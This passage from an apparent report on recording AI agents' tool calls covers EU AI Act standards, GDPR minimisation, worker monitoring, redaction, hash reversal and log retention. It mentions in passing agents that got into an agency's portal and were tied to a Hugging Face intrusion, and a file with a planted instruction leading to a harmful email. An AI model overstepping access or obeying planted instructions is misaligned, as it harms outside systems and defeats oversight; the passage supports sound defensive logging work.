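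The draft builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the international standard had reached its final draft but neither document was finished. *Artificial intelligence*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, dates the international standard to 2026 but still lists the German edition as a project. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition. If that date holds, companies will have less than six months between publication and the start of the duties for Annex III systems. Late standards were one of the reasons Parliament and the Council gave for the Omnibus.

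The drafts are unlikely to settle what a tool-call record must contain. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes a draft of the international standard that includes a sample data structure but no compulsory format. The draft covers failed operations and retries, which would help an investigator tell whether Ana's email went out twice. It calls for user IDs only "where privacy permits", which leaves the company to decide when to record them.

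### Minimisation and storage limits under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers information about identifiable people, still applies alongside the AI Act. Much of Ana's query result may fall outside it, because an unpaid invoice from a large company isn't usually about a person, and neither is a shared address such as `accounts@norbury.example`. If Norbury Paper were one self-employed person, both would be personal data. The entry `user=ana` is personal data either way.

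Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, a company may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Under storage limitation, it may keep that data in a form that identifies people only as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR doesn't set a retention period for logs in days, so Ana's employer has to choose one and justify it, for example by pointing out that suppliers usually complain within two months.

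A company has a stronger reason to keep a record if it can name the question it expects to answer, such as which suppliers received an email, and the fields needed to answer it. Answering that question doesn't require a copy of the payroll table, even if the agent once read it. "We might need it one day" is a poor reason because it would justify keeping everything forever.

### Monitoring the agent also monitors Ana

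A transcript can include more about Ana than her work on invoices. She might tell the agent, "Send these before Thursday, I'm at the hospital then." Her manager could also use the transcript and its timestamps to see when she starts work, how long she takes to approve an email and how often she corrects her own instructions.

The GDPR restricts the use of data for a new purpose, so an employer that collected the log for security investigations can't simply reuse it to rate clerks. If the employer bought an AI system to evaluate staff from their agent logs, that system could be high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act. The employer would then have to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it. The Act also lets EU countries adopt stronger protections for workers.

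In guidance for security teams, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want readable records of what agents retrieved. But the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, in its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, tells employers to be clear about their purpose and to choose the least intrusive way of achieving it. An employer can satisfy both by recording the agent's calls in detail but restricting who may read the records and for what reason.

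Workers also need to know about the monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had recorded an engineer's messages on a work account and dismissed him for using it privately. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to private life, partly because the Romanian courts hadn't established whether the employer had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring. An employer that stores every conversation with an agent may therefore need to give workers a more specific notice than "we may monitor company systems."

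### Redaction

Redaction replaces sensitive values with placeholders. Below is part of the record of an email about invoice 20418, in full, with redaction, and with hashes and a pseudonym:

```
full      user=ana     to=accounts@norbury.example  invoice=20418
redacted  user=[USER]  to=[EMAIL]                   invoice=[NUMBER]
hashed    user=u_7f3a  to=h:52c9..e10b              invoice=h:b804..3d7a
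```

A redacted log would still work well for investigating the supplier's complaint. If it showed a single email with four `[EMAIL]` recipients and twelve `[NUMBER]` invoices, the agent evidently put all the suppliers' invoices into one message. But the investigator couldn't tell whether any recipient was an outsider. Keeping the domain, as in `[EMAIL]@norbury.example`, would solve most of that problem with little loss of privacy.

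Automatic redaction misses some sensitive information and deletes some that should be kept. A simple rule can find an email address by its format but will miss "the owner is in hospital until March". A rule that removes every five-digit number may delete amounts along with invoice numbers. The harness should redact the record before exporting it; otherwise the original may survive in another log or a backup.

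Passwords and access keys are the clearest case for redaction. After a theft, an investigator needs to know which credential to replace, so a log can record a harmless identifier instead of the credential itself.

### Why someone can reverse a plain hash

Hashing seems to be a better compromise, because the same value always produces the same hash. An investigator could see that the recipient's address in the email matches the one in the query result without seeing either address. Calculating the original value from a SHA-256 hash is also impractical.

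But nobody needs to calculate it if there are few possible values. Someone who steals the log and knows that invoice numbers have five digits can hash every candidate until one matches (the hashes here are invented):

```
stolen log      b804..3d7a

hash("00000")   19fe..a26c   no match
hash("00001")   c375..0e98   no match
...
hash("20418")   b804..3d7a   match
```

At an assumed speed of one million hashes per second, the search doesn't take long:

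| Hashed value | Number of candidates | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Address from a list of 5,000 suppliers | 5,000 | 0.005 seconds |
| Date of birth in the last 100 years | about 36,500 | 0.04 seconds |
| Five-digit invoice number | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| Nine-digit tax number | 1 billion | 17 minutes |
| Random 128-bit access key | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years |

A plain hash protects a long random key, but not an invoice number, a name, a salary or a postcode.

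A keyed hash, such as HMAC, also uses a secret key:

```
HMAC(key, "20418") = 6e13..f7d5
```

A thief without the key can't test guesses. The company can keep the key from the people who read the log and still let an investigator request a comparison. If Norbury complains, the investigator can have its address hashed with the key and search the log for the result. The company should log these requests too, because anyone who can make unlimited requests can try every invoice number.

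The harness has to hash each field separately, because if it hashes the whole SQL query, one extra space changes the hash. Separate hashes still only allow exact matching, so they can't be used to calculate totals or find paraphrases. They also reveal repetition, so a reader who knows that the company pays one supplier every Monday might guess which hash is that supplier's.

An investigator can use a hash of the email's text to check whether the supplier's copy matches the original, but can't read the text from the hash. The check only works if the mail service hasn't changed the text and the supplier is willing to provide its copy.

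### Pseudonyms for users

The log can contain a random pseudonym such as `u_7f3a` instead of `ana`, with a separate table linking the pseudonym to her name. Security staff can still build a baseline for `u_7f3a` and notice unusual activity. If they find a serious problem, someone else, perhaps the data protection officer, can look up the name and record the reason for doing so.

This prevents casual browsing, but it doesn't make the log anonymous. The company can still identify Ana, so the GDPR still applies. The payload can also reveal her identity, for instance if the email ends "Kind regards, Ana". Even without her name, colleagues may be able to identify her because they know that only one clerk works on supplier payments at 07:00.

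The pseudonym has to replace the real name in every log that the same people can read. In the delegation arrangement, the tool server's log contains `sub=ana`, and the trace ID connects that entry to the harness's record. Anyone with access to both can link the pseudonym to Ana without the table.

Changing the pseudonym every month would make Ana harder to track, but it would also restart her baseline each time, making a slow theft harder to notice. For an employer investigating its own agents, one stable pseudonym with strict control over the table seems the better choice.

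### Payloads only for risky calls

The harness could keep payloads only for calls that send data out, change something or touch sensitive tables. For Ana's task, it would store the full email but only metadata for the query and the file read. The company could answer the supplier's complaint from the email alone.

The weakness is that a call's importance may become clear only later. Reading the file of standard wording looks like the least risky of the three calls, but if that file contained a planted instruction, the record would show the harmful email but not the text that caused it.

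A better version keeps every payload for a short time and then deletes those from tasks that nobody has questioned. If a monitor flags the email or a supplier complains, the harness keeps all the payloads from that task. This works only if the flag or complaint arrives before the deletion.

### Short retention for content, long for metadata

Suppose the company keeps payloads for 30 days and metadata for a year. After three months, only the metadata would be left, and the company could no longer use its own log to explain the supplier's complaint.

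The company also has to delete every copy. The invoices may be on the query's span, in the message history of later model requests, in the model provider's logs and in a backup. If the company clears only the tool-call spans, the other copies remain, and investigators may not know where to find them.

A company can make logged content unreadable even if it uses hash chains and append-only storage. The harness encrypts each payload with a separate key, chains the encrypted entries and stores the keys elsewhere. To delete a payload, the company destroys every copy of its key. The encrypted text stays in place and the chain still verifies, but nobody can read the content. If the chain instead contains a plain hash of the payload, someone could still guess an invoice number after the deletion and check the guess against the hash.

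### Retention compared with the time to discovery

An investigation can start long after the event it concerns. Staff at Services Australia read OpenAI's email 84 days after the agent got into the agency's portal. The table applies several common retention periods to a log entry from the day of the access, but doesn't show what either organisation actually kept.

| Retention period | Example | Time left when agency staff read the email |
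|---|---|---|
| 30 days | OpenAI's usual maximum in 2025 for logs used to detect abuse of its API | None; the entry expired 54 days earlier |
| 90 days | The event history in Amazon's CloudTrail | 6 days |
| 180 days | Microsoft 365's standard audit log | 96 days |

By the time the agency confirmed the vulnerability, a 90-day log would have had only two days left. CloudTrail customers can save fuller logs separately and keep them longer. But a provider may keep logs only for its own use, so its retention period doesn't guarantee that customers can access them.

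The other incidents of 2026 were discovered sooner. The UK's AI Security Institute discovered its agents' behaviour after three days. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, 11 days after the first action that Hugging Face recovered. But OpenAI's account of the events leading to the intrusion starts on 8 May, 73 days before it made that connection. If OpenAI had kept logs for only 30 days, it would have lost the earliest records unless someone had preserved them after an earlier alert.

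For agents that can reach outside systems, 30 days is therefore too short a time to keep the contents of outgoing calls, and 90 days leaves little room for a late report. Six months would have covered all three cases, which supports keeping those contents for about that long, with tighter access after the first few weeks. The three cases give less reason to keep everything Ana typed.

Even six months may be too optimistic, because these delays come only from incidents that someone discovered. The logs that could reveal an unnoticed intrusion may already be gone. A company should at least suspend log deletion as soon as it suspects an incident, including for agents that don't yet seem to be involved. Otherwise routine deletion continues while investigators are still working out which records they need.
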